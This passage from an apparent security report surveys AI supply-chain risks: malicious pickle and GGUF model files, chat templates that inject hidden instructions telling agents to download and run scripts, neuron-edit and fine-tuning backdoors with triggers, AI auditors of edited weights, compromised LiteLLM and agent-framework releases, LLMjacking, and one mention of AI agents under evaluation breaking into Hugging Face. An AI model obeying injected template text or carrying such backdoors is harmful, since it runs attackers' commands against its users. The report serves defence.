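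The next step is to compare the file's hash with the one the developer published. The published hash has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it. Developers can solve this problem by signing the hash with a private key, so that users can check the digital signature with the matching public key. An intruder who takes over the download page but not the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

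A valid signature proves where a file came from but not that it is harmless, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras*. A criminal can sign a malicious model with their own key. An honest developer can also sign a harmful model without knowing that its training data was poisoned or that an employee edited its weights before release. Signatures are most useful when the user already has a reason to trust the signer.

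A bill of materials lists the base model, datasets and software packages that went into a product, ideally with a version and hash for each. If someone later reports that a dataset or base model was malicious, the company can use the list to find which of its systems contain it. The list doesn't detect attacks itself. Zeng and colleagues name two schemes for such records: AIBOM, from OWASP, and C2PA, which began as a standard for authenticating images and other media.

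Hashes can also identify known malicious files under a new name, but only if the copies are exact. On 29 November 2026, two days after a researcher exposed the malicious models described below, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a copy was still available from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick identified the copy by its hash, without downloading the model.

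Many people use a compressed version of a model that a stranger made to fit on an ordinary computer, instead of downloading the developer's own files. The original developer has published no hash for the compressed version. A company can avoid this problem by downloading the official weights and compressing them itself.

### Looking at the files without loading them

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can call any Python function. Loading the file runs the instructions, including any that an attacker has added.

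The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only data. A file begins with a list giving the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. It also rejects a file if the listed tensors don't fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program to the end.

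Safetensors does not protect a user who runs another file from the same repository. The fake Privacy Filter infected users' computers through a separate loading script, so a cautious company should also refuse models that only run with the publisher's code. The format does not protect against backdoors either, because poisoned weights are still valid numbers.

Scanners look for suspicious instructions in pickle files without loading them, but attackers can disguise the instructions. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research in which disguised files got past current tools. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198) describes a March 2026 case in which a file presented as a language model contained no weights, only a pickle program that gave the attacker control of the machine. It stayed online for three days and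 was downloaded 108 times. Each of Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not yet finished. Checking the file's size would have exposed it, because it was only 10.2 kilobytes and even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, the safest course is to convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access, and to take only the converted file off that machine.

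### Reading the chat template

The chat template combines the system's instructions and the conversation into the single text that the model receives, with markers that separate the speakers. GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights, while models in other formats usually have it in a separate file.

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that common programs for running GGUF models restrict the template, so it cannot run commands on the computer directly. It can still add text to the conversation without showing it in the chat window. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project, malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day.

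Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k. Both had a Windows program for remote control and theft hidden after the last tensor, in a part of the file that model-running software ignores. The template made the model begin each answer with a command. A user who copied the command into a terminal would have started the hidden program.

The other three were identical copies of one small model from the account timdedid. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an agent to download and run a script. Unlike the rare strings that trigger many laboratory backdoors, this phrase would appear almost immediately in normal use.

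Mir2k uploaded its models with clean templates and changed the templates days later, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A company that read the template on the first day but let its software fetch the newest version would have received the malicious one. Companies can defend against this by pinning the exact version they use and repeating the checks before every update.

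The title of Düzgün's article overstates the harm because, according to the article, one person can account for several downloads. Loading the models also didn't infect a computer by itself. According to ThreatRoundup, the user had to paste the command or give an agent permission to run commands, and early downloads of the Mir2k models lacked the trigger. Nobody has published a count of infected machines.

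Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag these files. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level* had already demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), by Fogel and colleagues, reported in February that poisoned templates passed the automated scans on the largest platform for sharing models. In the same month, *BadTemplate* (2026) described tests of a similar attack on nine language models.

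Templates are among the easier parts of a download to check, because they are readable text. A reviewer can compare the template with the one the original developer published and look for added sentences or conditions that depend on the user's words. A company can also replace the supplied template with one it has already reviewed.

### Finding five repositories among three million

The malspark result also shows why scanning an entire site is hard. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

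**3,273,384 harmless repositories × 0.001 ≈ 3,273 false alarms**

Only five of the 3,278 flagged repositories would be malicious. At ten minutes each, an analyst would need about 546 hours, or nearly fourteen working weeks, to check them all, and people would upload many more models in that time.

Scanning a narrower group of models helps. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files. All five malicious models were also advertised as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their safety training. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models with that or a similar tag in July.

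| Repositories scanned | Number | False alarms at 0.1% | Share of flagged repositories that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public models | 3,273,389 | 3,273 | 0.15% |
| Those with GGUF files | 226,310 | 226 | 2.2% |
| Those tagged as uncensored | About 6,500 | 6 or 7 | About 43% |

The last row is optimistic because the count is four months older than the scan, and because the calculation relies on knowing that attackers had already chosen uncensored models. If a platform checked only those models, attackers would soon use a different label.

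A scanner that raises too many false alarms for Hugging Face can still work well for a customer that checks only the models it intends to use. At twenty models a year, a scanner with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise one false alarm about every fifty years.

The actual number may also be higher than five. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data and could not have detected a backdoor in the weights, so it doesn't show that the other 3.27 million repositories are safe.

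### Inspecting the weights

In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft showed that they could put a backdoor in a model's weights by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that number in the thousands in each layer. They edited neurons that have almost no effect on the model's normal output, and they did not retrain the model. The edited model wrote a chosen command whenever a trigger appeared in a request or in the output of a tool. An agent would then run that command with whatever permissions it had. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) introduced the work, and Zeng and colleagues describe the experiments.

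The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. They could be an employee, someone with a stolen account, or a stranger who publishes an altered copy of a popular model. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. On recorded sessions, the model produced the command in at least 98.8% of those with the trigger and in none without it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports similar success when the model wrote freely, although with one configuration it also wrote the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. In two larger models, the success rate ranged from 51% to 99.5%. These tests used a harmless command and measured how often the model wrote it, not how often a complete attack would succeed.

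Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edits. In a test for agents, one of the larger models solved 41 of 88 tasks (46.6%) before the edit and 37 (42.0%) after it. The model attempted each task only once each time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues then asked two AI agents to examine the weights of 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. The agents could run each model but did not have the original weights or know the trigger.

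| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

An accusation from either agent was strong evidence. Opus was about 29 times as likely to accuse an edited model as a clean one, and Astra about 75 times. A clean verdict from Opus was much weaker evidence. Opus gave one to 93% of the clean models but also to 41% of the edited ones, so its approval reduces the odds that a model contains such an edit by only slightly more than half. Astra never called a model clean, so a buyer can't use it to approve one.

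The researchers also used what the agents had noticed to build a faster detector based on measurements of each neuron. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. With so few clean models, the true rate could be from about 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, the detector would flag about 317,000 harmless repositories if Hugging Face could run it on every repository it hosts. The detector has been tested only on the kind of edit it was built to find, in variants of the same three base models. It may therefore do worse against an attacker who spreads the change across more neurons.

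Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base model is more reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft recommends doing this before deployment and after every update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas the planted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. The comparison requires a trusted copy of the base model, which is another reason to reject a model whose publisher won't name its base.

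A backdoor added through fine-tuning is harder to find this way, because its changes may be spread out like those of any legitimate fine-tune. Microsoft designed its trigger scanner, whose test results appear earlier in the report, for this case. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind it, starts from the observation that backdoored models memorise their poisoned examples. According to AI News, such a model will often reproduce those examples, including the trigger, when given only the markers that normally begin a conversation. A model with seven directly edited neurons may have no memorised examples to reproduce. A company with the resources to run both the scanner and the comparison with the original should therefore do so, because each may catch backdoors that the other misses.

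### Testing the model on an isolated machine

After these checks, the company can load the model on a machine that holds no real passwords or customer data. If the model will work as an agent, testers can give it false credentials and record every command and network connection it attempts. This can catch malware that the file scan missed, and testers will easily notice a template that interferes with every answer.

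A test reveals a backdoor only if it includes the trigger. Testers can improve their chances by imitating the conditions in which the model will be used, including the names of the company's servers and code repositories. They can also set the clock forward, because one of Microsoft's demonstrations used a change of date as the trigger. Even so, passing a thousand tests is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor triggered by one unusual string.

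Behavioural tests are better at finding faults that affect ordinary answers, such as a falsehood about a product or a tendency to write insecure code. File scans cannot find these faults, and weight inspection is not designed to find them. Testers should run the exact compressed file that the company will deploy, because compression can activate malicious behaviour.

Even a model that passes every check should start with few permissions. Zeng and colleagues recommend giving an agent access to credentials and production systems only when it needs them, and requiring a person to approve important actions. This limits the damage from an undetected backdoor, however it was introduced.

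### Checking a fine-tuning dataset

A company can unknowingly plant a backdoor in a clean model by fine-tuning it on a poisoned dataset it downloaded. Microsoft's study *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for coding agents can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

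Other researchers have built such backdoors with modest amounts of data. The attack in *Kerkoporta* (2026) trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 solved programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 more. The tests covered three coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used a similar two-stage method on models that call tools. They warn that developers often adopt a fine-tuned model after checking little more than its leaderboard score.

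The small size of these datasets helps the defender as well. Nobody can read the billions of pages used in pretraining, but one person could look at 2,400 examples for a minute each in 40 hours. Before this review, the company should confirm the source and hash, and refuse any dataset that needs its publisher's own code to load. Software can then pick out the examples that most need review. In programming data, these include commands that download something and run it, unfamiliar web addresses, and encoded text. The company can also search for rare strings that keep appearing with the same kind of answer, as with the flipped labels in the previous section.

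A careful attacker can write examples that look harmless individually, so some poisoned examples may get past this reading. Unlike somebody who downloads a finished model, the company has the weights from before and after the fine-tuning. It can train one copy with the new dataset and one without it, then run the trigger scanner on both. If only the first copy produces suspicious results, the dataset is the likely cause.

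### What developers do in practice

Few developers seem to make any of these checks in their code. Nguyen and colleagues tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public code on GitHub, referenced more than 21,000 times across over 5,000 repositories. The flagged models had also spread into 419 fine-tuned models, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 online applications.

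One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, some of which kept the same unsafe file format.

The researchers then looked for common patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, excluding test code. They found no code in any of the patterns that verified where a model came from or made it safe to load. Developers often switched off a safety setting or relied on the loading software's defaults.

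These figures count models that a scanner flagged, which is why they are so much larger than malspark's five. A flag may mean only that a file could run code of a kind the scanner is designed to flag. The method also cannot detect checks made outside the code, such as a security team's approval of a model before use, and a search for common patterns would miss a few careful developers. The study is still good evidence that most public projects leave safety to the platform and the loading software.

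A company can make the checks harder to skip by keeping approved models in a private store and blocking its other machines from downloading models directly. One team then checks each version of a model once and records the version and its hash. A developer who needs a model quickly has to ask that team, so the store will only work if approval takes hours rather than weeks.

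## Securing the software, build systems and servers around a model

A model that passes every check still depends on third-party software and on servers that hold keys and customers' data. An attacker can break into these systems without knowing anything about machine learning. Anyone holding a stolen key can use it, and criminals steal keys from AI companies in much the same ways as from online shops.

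### What attackers want

Keys are the most useful thing to steal because they give access to so many other systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that an AI gateway holds the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. An intruder reached Mercor through one of these gateways, LiteLLM. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments on which the security company Wiz has data.

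Attackers also want computing power to run expensive models or mine cryptocurrency at somebody else's expense. They want customer data too, including the prompts and answers that pass through the gateway and any customer datasets that model-hosting firms store. An intruder may also find the model weights, and the next section covers their theft.

Attackers who get into a project like LiteLLM can reach everyone who installs its software. This happened twice in 2026.

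### March 2026: a corrupted security scanner

Many software projects use continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically tests and packages each new version of the code. LiteLLM's CI included Trivy, a free security scanner. According to Akamai (2026), a criminal group called TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy's project through a badly configured workflow and used it three weeks later, on 19 March, to take over Trivy's release process.

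Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) why a corrupted scanner could do so much damage to the company. Its CI did not pin the scanner, Trivy, to a version that anyone had checked. All the CI steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets meant for other steps, including permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM releases.

On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they seem to have uploaded the files without going through the official release pipeline. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from any machine that ran it. Trend Micro (2026) reports that engineers noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines. Without that bug, the malicious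 versions might have stayed online much longer.

Accounts of the attack's size differ. LiteLLM says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) describes a separate analysis by Daniel Hnyk, which found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figure for the time online is probably more accurate, since PyPI quarantined the packages, but nobody has reconciled the download counts.

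Either count shows how many users install whatever version is newest. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so the share of installs that fetched a malicious version was:

**119,000 ÷ (152 minutes × 1,700) ≈ 46%**

With Hnyk's numbers, the share is about 60%.

The security company CloudSEK gives a much larger figure, linking the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 CI pipelines. The headline of Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents this as exposed credentials. But Codekeeper's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* notes that CloudSEK calls the figures reconstructed exposure and does not claim that any particular organisation was breached. Mercor is one company that was breached.

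### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but seven months later the new process built and signed malware. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists the changes, which included a separate repository for releases, short-lived publishing credentials and digital signatures on container images (ready-to-run packages of the software).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

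An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The tool contained a token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The tool needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker then extracted the CI's secrets, including two more engineers' tokens, by adding code to internal repositories.

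Next, the attacker tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. Publishing a release normally required a further approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

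The malicious version was on PyPI from about 11:40 UTC until 13:23 on 21 October. Infected container images remained available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Park cautions that this includes downloads by mirrors and CI caches. The number of infected machines could therefore be lower, although one cached copy can also infect several machines. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, trace the infection to Python's startup files. The malware therefore ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM.

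About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

Each step in the two attacks relied on a weakness that an ordinary control could have removed:

| Attack | What the attacker relied on | Control that would have stopped it |
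|---|---|---|
| March | A workflow in Trivy's project that exposed a token | No secrets for workflows that outsiders can trigger |
| March | A stolen token that still worked three weeks later | Tokens that expire within days |
| March | A CI that did not pin its scanner | A pinned version of the scanner |
| March | A scanner that could read publishing credentials | A separate environment for each CI step |
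| March | Credentials that could publish from any computer | Short-lived credentials that only the official pipeline can obtain |
| October | A leaked key that still worked after 136 days | Revocation on the day of the leak |
| October | An agent tool that held the owner's token | A separate account that can only propose changes |
| October | Secrets that any new code in the CI could read | Secrets that only reviewed code can use |
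| October | An owner who could switch off the release restriction alone | A second person's approval for changes to the restriction |
| October | Two engineers' tokens that were enough for a release | Approval from a physical device |
| Both | Users who installed the newest version at once | Pinned versions, or a delay of a few days |

Requiring the physical device would not have been enough by itself in October because, as Wang notes, someone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed that rule as well. Revoking the leaked key would have been the simplest fix and would have blocked the attacker's access before any of the other weaknesses mattered.

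### Stolen access to models, and its resale

The October attacker wanted to know which models a stolen account could run, which is typical of LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on a victim's account or sell the access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) summarises cases seen by Google's threat researchers and its incident response firm Mandiant. Attackers ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day on some victims' accounts, and the total at some organisations reached $1 million before the victims cut off the access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

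A reseller can undercut the official price because the victim pays for the computing. At $100,000 a day, each hour before the victim notices costs about $4,200.

Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, considers its two breaches part of this wave. On 6 October it discovered that criminals had taken billing information and secrets belonging to a limited number of customers. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. The stolen or exposed material included datasets and customers' payment histories.

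Notion, a workplace software company, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run openly released models and to classify how its own customers used AI. Fireworks first told Notion about the incident on 2 November. On 6 November, 13 days after the intrusion into the development machines, it warned that intruders might have reached Notion's customers' data. Notion disconnected Fireworks, deleted the data it held there and switched off the feature that depended on it. Notion's customers could have done little to prevent this, and many had probably never heard of Fireworks or its cloud provider.

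### Poisoned packages and hijacked clusters

On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, to PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that both were gone within 55 minutes of the first upload. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) says that the malicious versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Microsoft's and GitHub's build systems.

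The malware sent the stolen data to a free public service that stores at most 100 requests per address, which limited the damage. Read confirmed that the service captured no more than 50. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 220 in 55 minutes. But even one captured request can contain a working cloud key.

Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got permission to publish. Read has not linked the case to an earlier one in which attackers stole the publishing token for another Microsoft package. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, describes a related failure in which attackers used one contributor's account in a PyPI attack on 19 May and again on 5 June to plant malware in a Microsoft code repository. The malware would run when someone opened the repository's folder in a code editor or started certain AI coding tools. StepSecurity concludes that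 either some of the stolen credentials had not been replaced or the attackers had compromised the contributor again.

A malicious release can do serious harm within minutes. In May 2026, attackers published a poisoned version of an extension for a popular code editor. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that it was available for about 18 minutes, carried a verified-publisher badge, and led to the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. OpenAI and Mistral AI were among the downstream victims.

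The ShadowRay attacks exploited Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across a group of machines, called a cluster. Ray's maker, Anyscale, designed it for use inside a trusted network, so the interface for submitting jobs did not require a login. Many users put it on the open internet anyway, so attackers needed no stolen password or poisoned package. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been hijacking exposed clusters for seven months, mining cryptocurrency on them and stealing credentials. Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a flaw, since it was part of the design, which shows how a list of known flaws can miss a serious risk. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which hijacked clusters spread the attack to others automatically.

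Intruders at this layer can be AI agents as well as people. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face.

### Exposed servers and tampering with hardware

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses at which a server accepts requests) on the open internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login check that the web server makes before passing a request on. These figures measure exposure rather than attacks, and some of the other 98% may check for a key in another way.

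Shriki reports that of 3,074 LiteLLM servers reachable from the internet, 9.6% (about 295) accepted the default master key or required no key. Anyone who found one of these could have used it as an administrator.

Shriki and a colleague then showed that an attacker could also take over the machine. In one part of LiteLLM, a request with an invalid token still opened a valid session. Another feature let administrators submit code for the server to run, but didn't adequately protect the rest of the machine from that code. LiteLLM has since released fixes.

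The chain of steps was a demonstration, but Wiz has recorded attackers using the invalid-token flaw on honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), attackers also tried to steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency and inject prompts on the decoys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes similar attacks that Microsoft has seen on exposed AI systems. Because decoys have no real users, attacks on them are good evidence that attackers are looking for such servers, but little evidence of how many real servers they have taken over.

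Tampering with hardware is much more speculative. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarises a report in which the security company Eclypsium argues that an attacker could change a model's behaviour through the machine it runs on. One route is firmware, the built-in software that controls a computer's parts. A small change to the running model might make it recommend an unsafe package or write code with a particular weakness. A hash of the weights file would not reveal the change, because the file on disk would stay the same. The report describes possible attacks rather than observed ones, and Eclypsium identifies the host machine's ordinary software as the easiest target. Most organisations should therefore secure their operating systems and drivers before their firmware.

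### Credentials that can do little and expire soon

The remaining defences are in the order most organisations should adopt them. The first is to give each credential only the permissions it needs. LiteLLM's agent tool needed to propose code changes in certain repositories, so a separate account with only that permission would have been enough. An attacker who stole its token could then only have proposed changes, which an engineer could have rejected.

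The same approach works for model access. A company can give each application its own gateway key, limited to the models it uses and to a daily budget. If a thief steals a key with a $200 daily limit, a day's delay in revoking it costs $200 instead of $100,000. The gateway holds the provider's original keys, so protecting it becomes more important.

Credentials should also expire. If LiteLLM's master key had been valid for only 90 days, it would have stopped working by 25 August, 46 days before the attacker used it. The stolen Trivy token would have needed a shorter lifetime, because the attackers waited only three weeks before using it.

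PyPI recommends publishing software through a system called Trusted Publishing. It gives a project's official build workflow a short-lived token at release time, so there is no permanent publishing password to steal. This would have blocked the direct uploads in March, but it did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the official workflow.

### Revoking a key as soon as it may have leaked

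Somebody may already have copied a leaked key from a public page, so staff should revoke the key before deleting it from the page. They should then try to log in with the old key and close the case only if the login fails. In May, LiteLLM's staff correctly identified which keys to revoke, but this test would have shown that one still worked.

Revoking secrets is harder after malware has been on a machine, because the attacker may have every secret the machine could reach. A company should therefore keep a list of what each server and build job can access. The order of cleanup also matters. Park warns that users of the October release had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, because the installer is written in Python and would have started the malware again. Companies should create new keys on a clean machine for the same reason.

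Missing one key can have serious consequences. After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and set out to revoke all tokens for its internal systems and suppliers.

### Pinned and delayed updates

In March, people who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its makers had pinned the packages inside it to exact versions. But Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not pin it tightly enough to exclude the malicious versions.

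Pinning a package by version number alone gives weak protection. PyPI advises developers to use a lock file that also records a hash of each package. Pinning a container image by its label is weaker still, because the publisher can move the label to a different image. In October, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to infected images for more than two hours.

Pinned software still needs updates, and waiting a few days before installing each one gives other people time to find malware. PyPI suggests three days as an example. The malicious releases described above were available for far less time than that:

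| Release | Time available |
|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October, on PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Microsoft agent-framework, November | 55 minutes |
| Code editor extension, May | About 18 minutes |

A three-day delay would have avoided all four attacks, but only because people caught them quickly. Users noticed the March malware because it crashed machines, and quieter malware could easily go undetected for more than three days. Delays also work partly because other people don't use them. PyPI received 13 reports from users in March, and some would have come later if everyone had waited. Researchers who scan new packages would still have had a chance to find the malware.

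The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. A company with a LiteLLM server on the open internet could not safely wait three days to fix the flaw that attackers were already exploiting. PyPI therefore recommends combining the delay with a scanner for known flaws. Some common update tools skip the delay for security fixes by default.

### A release pipeline that one account cannot change

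An organisation that publishes software, or builds its own AI services from source code, also has to protect its build system. Each CI step should run separately and have access to only the secrets it needs, which is how LiteLLM reorganised its pipeline after March. Only the publishing step should have permission to publish releases. PyPI warns against workflows that outsiders can trigger with their own input, like the one that exposed Trivy's token.

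There is some evidence from October that requiring a second person to approve each release helps. The attacker held several engineers' tokens but still could not get the change to the release repository approved. The restriction failed because the owner could remove it alone. Changing the restrictions should therefore require two people, and day-to-day work should never use an owner's account. Organisations should also be careful with temporary exceptions, since LiteLLM introduced one in the week of the attack.

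Users can check how a package was built, but the checks catch different attacks:

| Check by the user | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | agent-framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a record that the official pipeline built it? | Not yet in use | Passes | Probably fails |
| Does it match the public source code? | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Has it been out for three days? | Fails | Fails | Fails |

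A failed check helps the defender by stopping the installation. The October release passes the signature check because the official pipeline built and signed it. Its files did not match the source code on LiteLLM's public page, where the version with the same number was clean. Comparing a package with its source takes more work than checking a signature, so the package index or a security company is better suited to do it than each user.

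### Logins and separate networks

Every gateway, model server and cluster should require a login, and the owner should change any default key before connecting it to a network. People with access to code or publishing accounts should use two-factor authentication, preferably with a hardware key that a fake login page cannot copy. This protects only the login. The GitHub token stolen in October was issued after its owner had passed the two-factor check, and using it to make sensitive changes did not trigger another check.

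Most of these servers do not need to be on the open internet. Staff can reach them through a private network, which would have kept strangers away from the exposed Ray clusters even though Ray required no login. An organisation that has to offer public access can route it through a separate server that requires a login. Development machines should be on a different network from customers' data, so that an intruder who reaches one, as happened at Fireworks, does not automatically reach the other.

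Limiting outgoing connections is just as useful, because attackers cannot use stolen keys they never receive. A build machine usually needs to contact only a few addresses, and blocking all others would have stopped both the October and the November malware from sending out data. A rule against new domains would have stopped only the October malware, which sent its data to an eight-day-old domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. The November malware used an established public service.

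### Logs and alerts

Logs record what an intruder did, and they can reveal an attack in progress if somebody acts on them. The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organisation for 11 days before the malicious release. Wang believes that the attacker used several people's tokens partly to avoid conspicuous log entries. The attacker had to change the release restrictions, so an alert for any such change would have been harder to avoid.

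Monitoring spending is an easy way to detect LLMjacking. Suppose a company normally spends $500 a day on models and sets an alert at $1,000. A thief who spends $100,000 a day would trigger it in about 15 minutes if the day's spending starts at zero and the provider reports charges immediately. Providers often report charges late, so the gateway should count requests itself. At night, a hard limit is safer than an alert, but it stops the service for real customers too.

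Fake credentials can reveal theft that doesn't show up on the cloud bill. A company can put a fake cloud key on each build machine, give it no access to anything, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Malware that collects every key it finds will take the fake one too. In October, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon keys within about four and a half hours, so a fake key might have warned a victim the same day.

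Logs should not contain passwords or tokens, and a copy should go to an account that an intruder on the main system cannot change.

### What AI developers report

Reports of attacks cover serious failures. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examines everyday problems through developers' discussions. It is by Nguyen, Le and Babar, whose work on flagged Hugging Face models appears in the previous section. They used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on GitHub and Hugging Face, then analysed a sample of 753 posts in detail.

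The researchers identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, and grouped them under four themes: system and software, external tools and ecosystem, models, and data. Many of the problems arose because AI projects depend on many other components and developers cannot easily see how those components work. Developers often had no concrete solution for problems with models and data.

Like the surveys described earlier, the study can't show which attacks are most common. But it fits the cases above in that teams know what to do about a leaked key or a malicious package, even if they sometimes fail to do it, while a team that suspects a backdoor in its model may have no better option than to replace the model.

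## Protecting model weights from theft and models from copying through their outputs

A company cannot revoke a stolen model the way it can revoke a stolen key. Whoever has a working copy can run it for years, train away its refusals and pass it on. A thief can take the files that hold the weights, calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, or train another model to imitate those answers.

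| | Taking the files | Calculating weights from answers | Training an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to read the files, or the hardware that holds them | An account, if the interface reveals enough numerical detail | One or many accounts, plus a model of the thief's own to train |
| What the thief gets | The complete model | One layer and the model's width | A different model with some of the same skills |
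| How the owner might notice | Unusual reads of the files, large outgoing transfers | Many queries that ask for scores instead of text | Many similar prompts from linked accounts |

### Routes to the weight files

The best-known study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 routes an attacker could take. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software or using a stolen credential. Others involve people or physical access, including bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or plugging in a rigged USB cable, which costs $180 and can give full control of a computer. The list also includes copying a model through its outputs.

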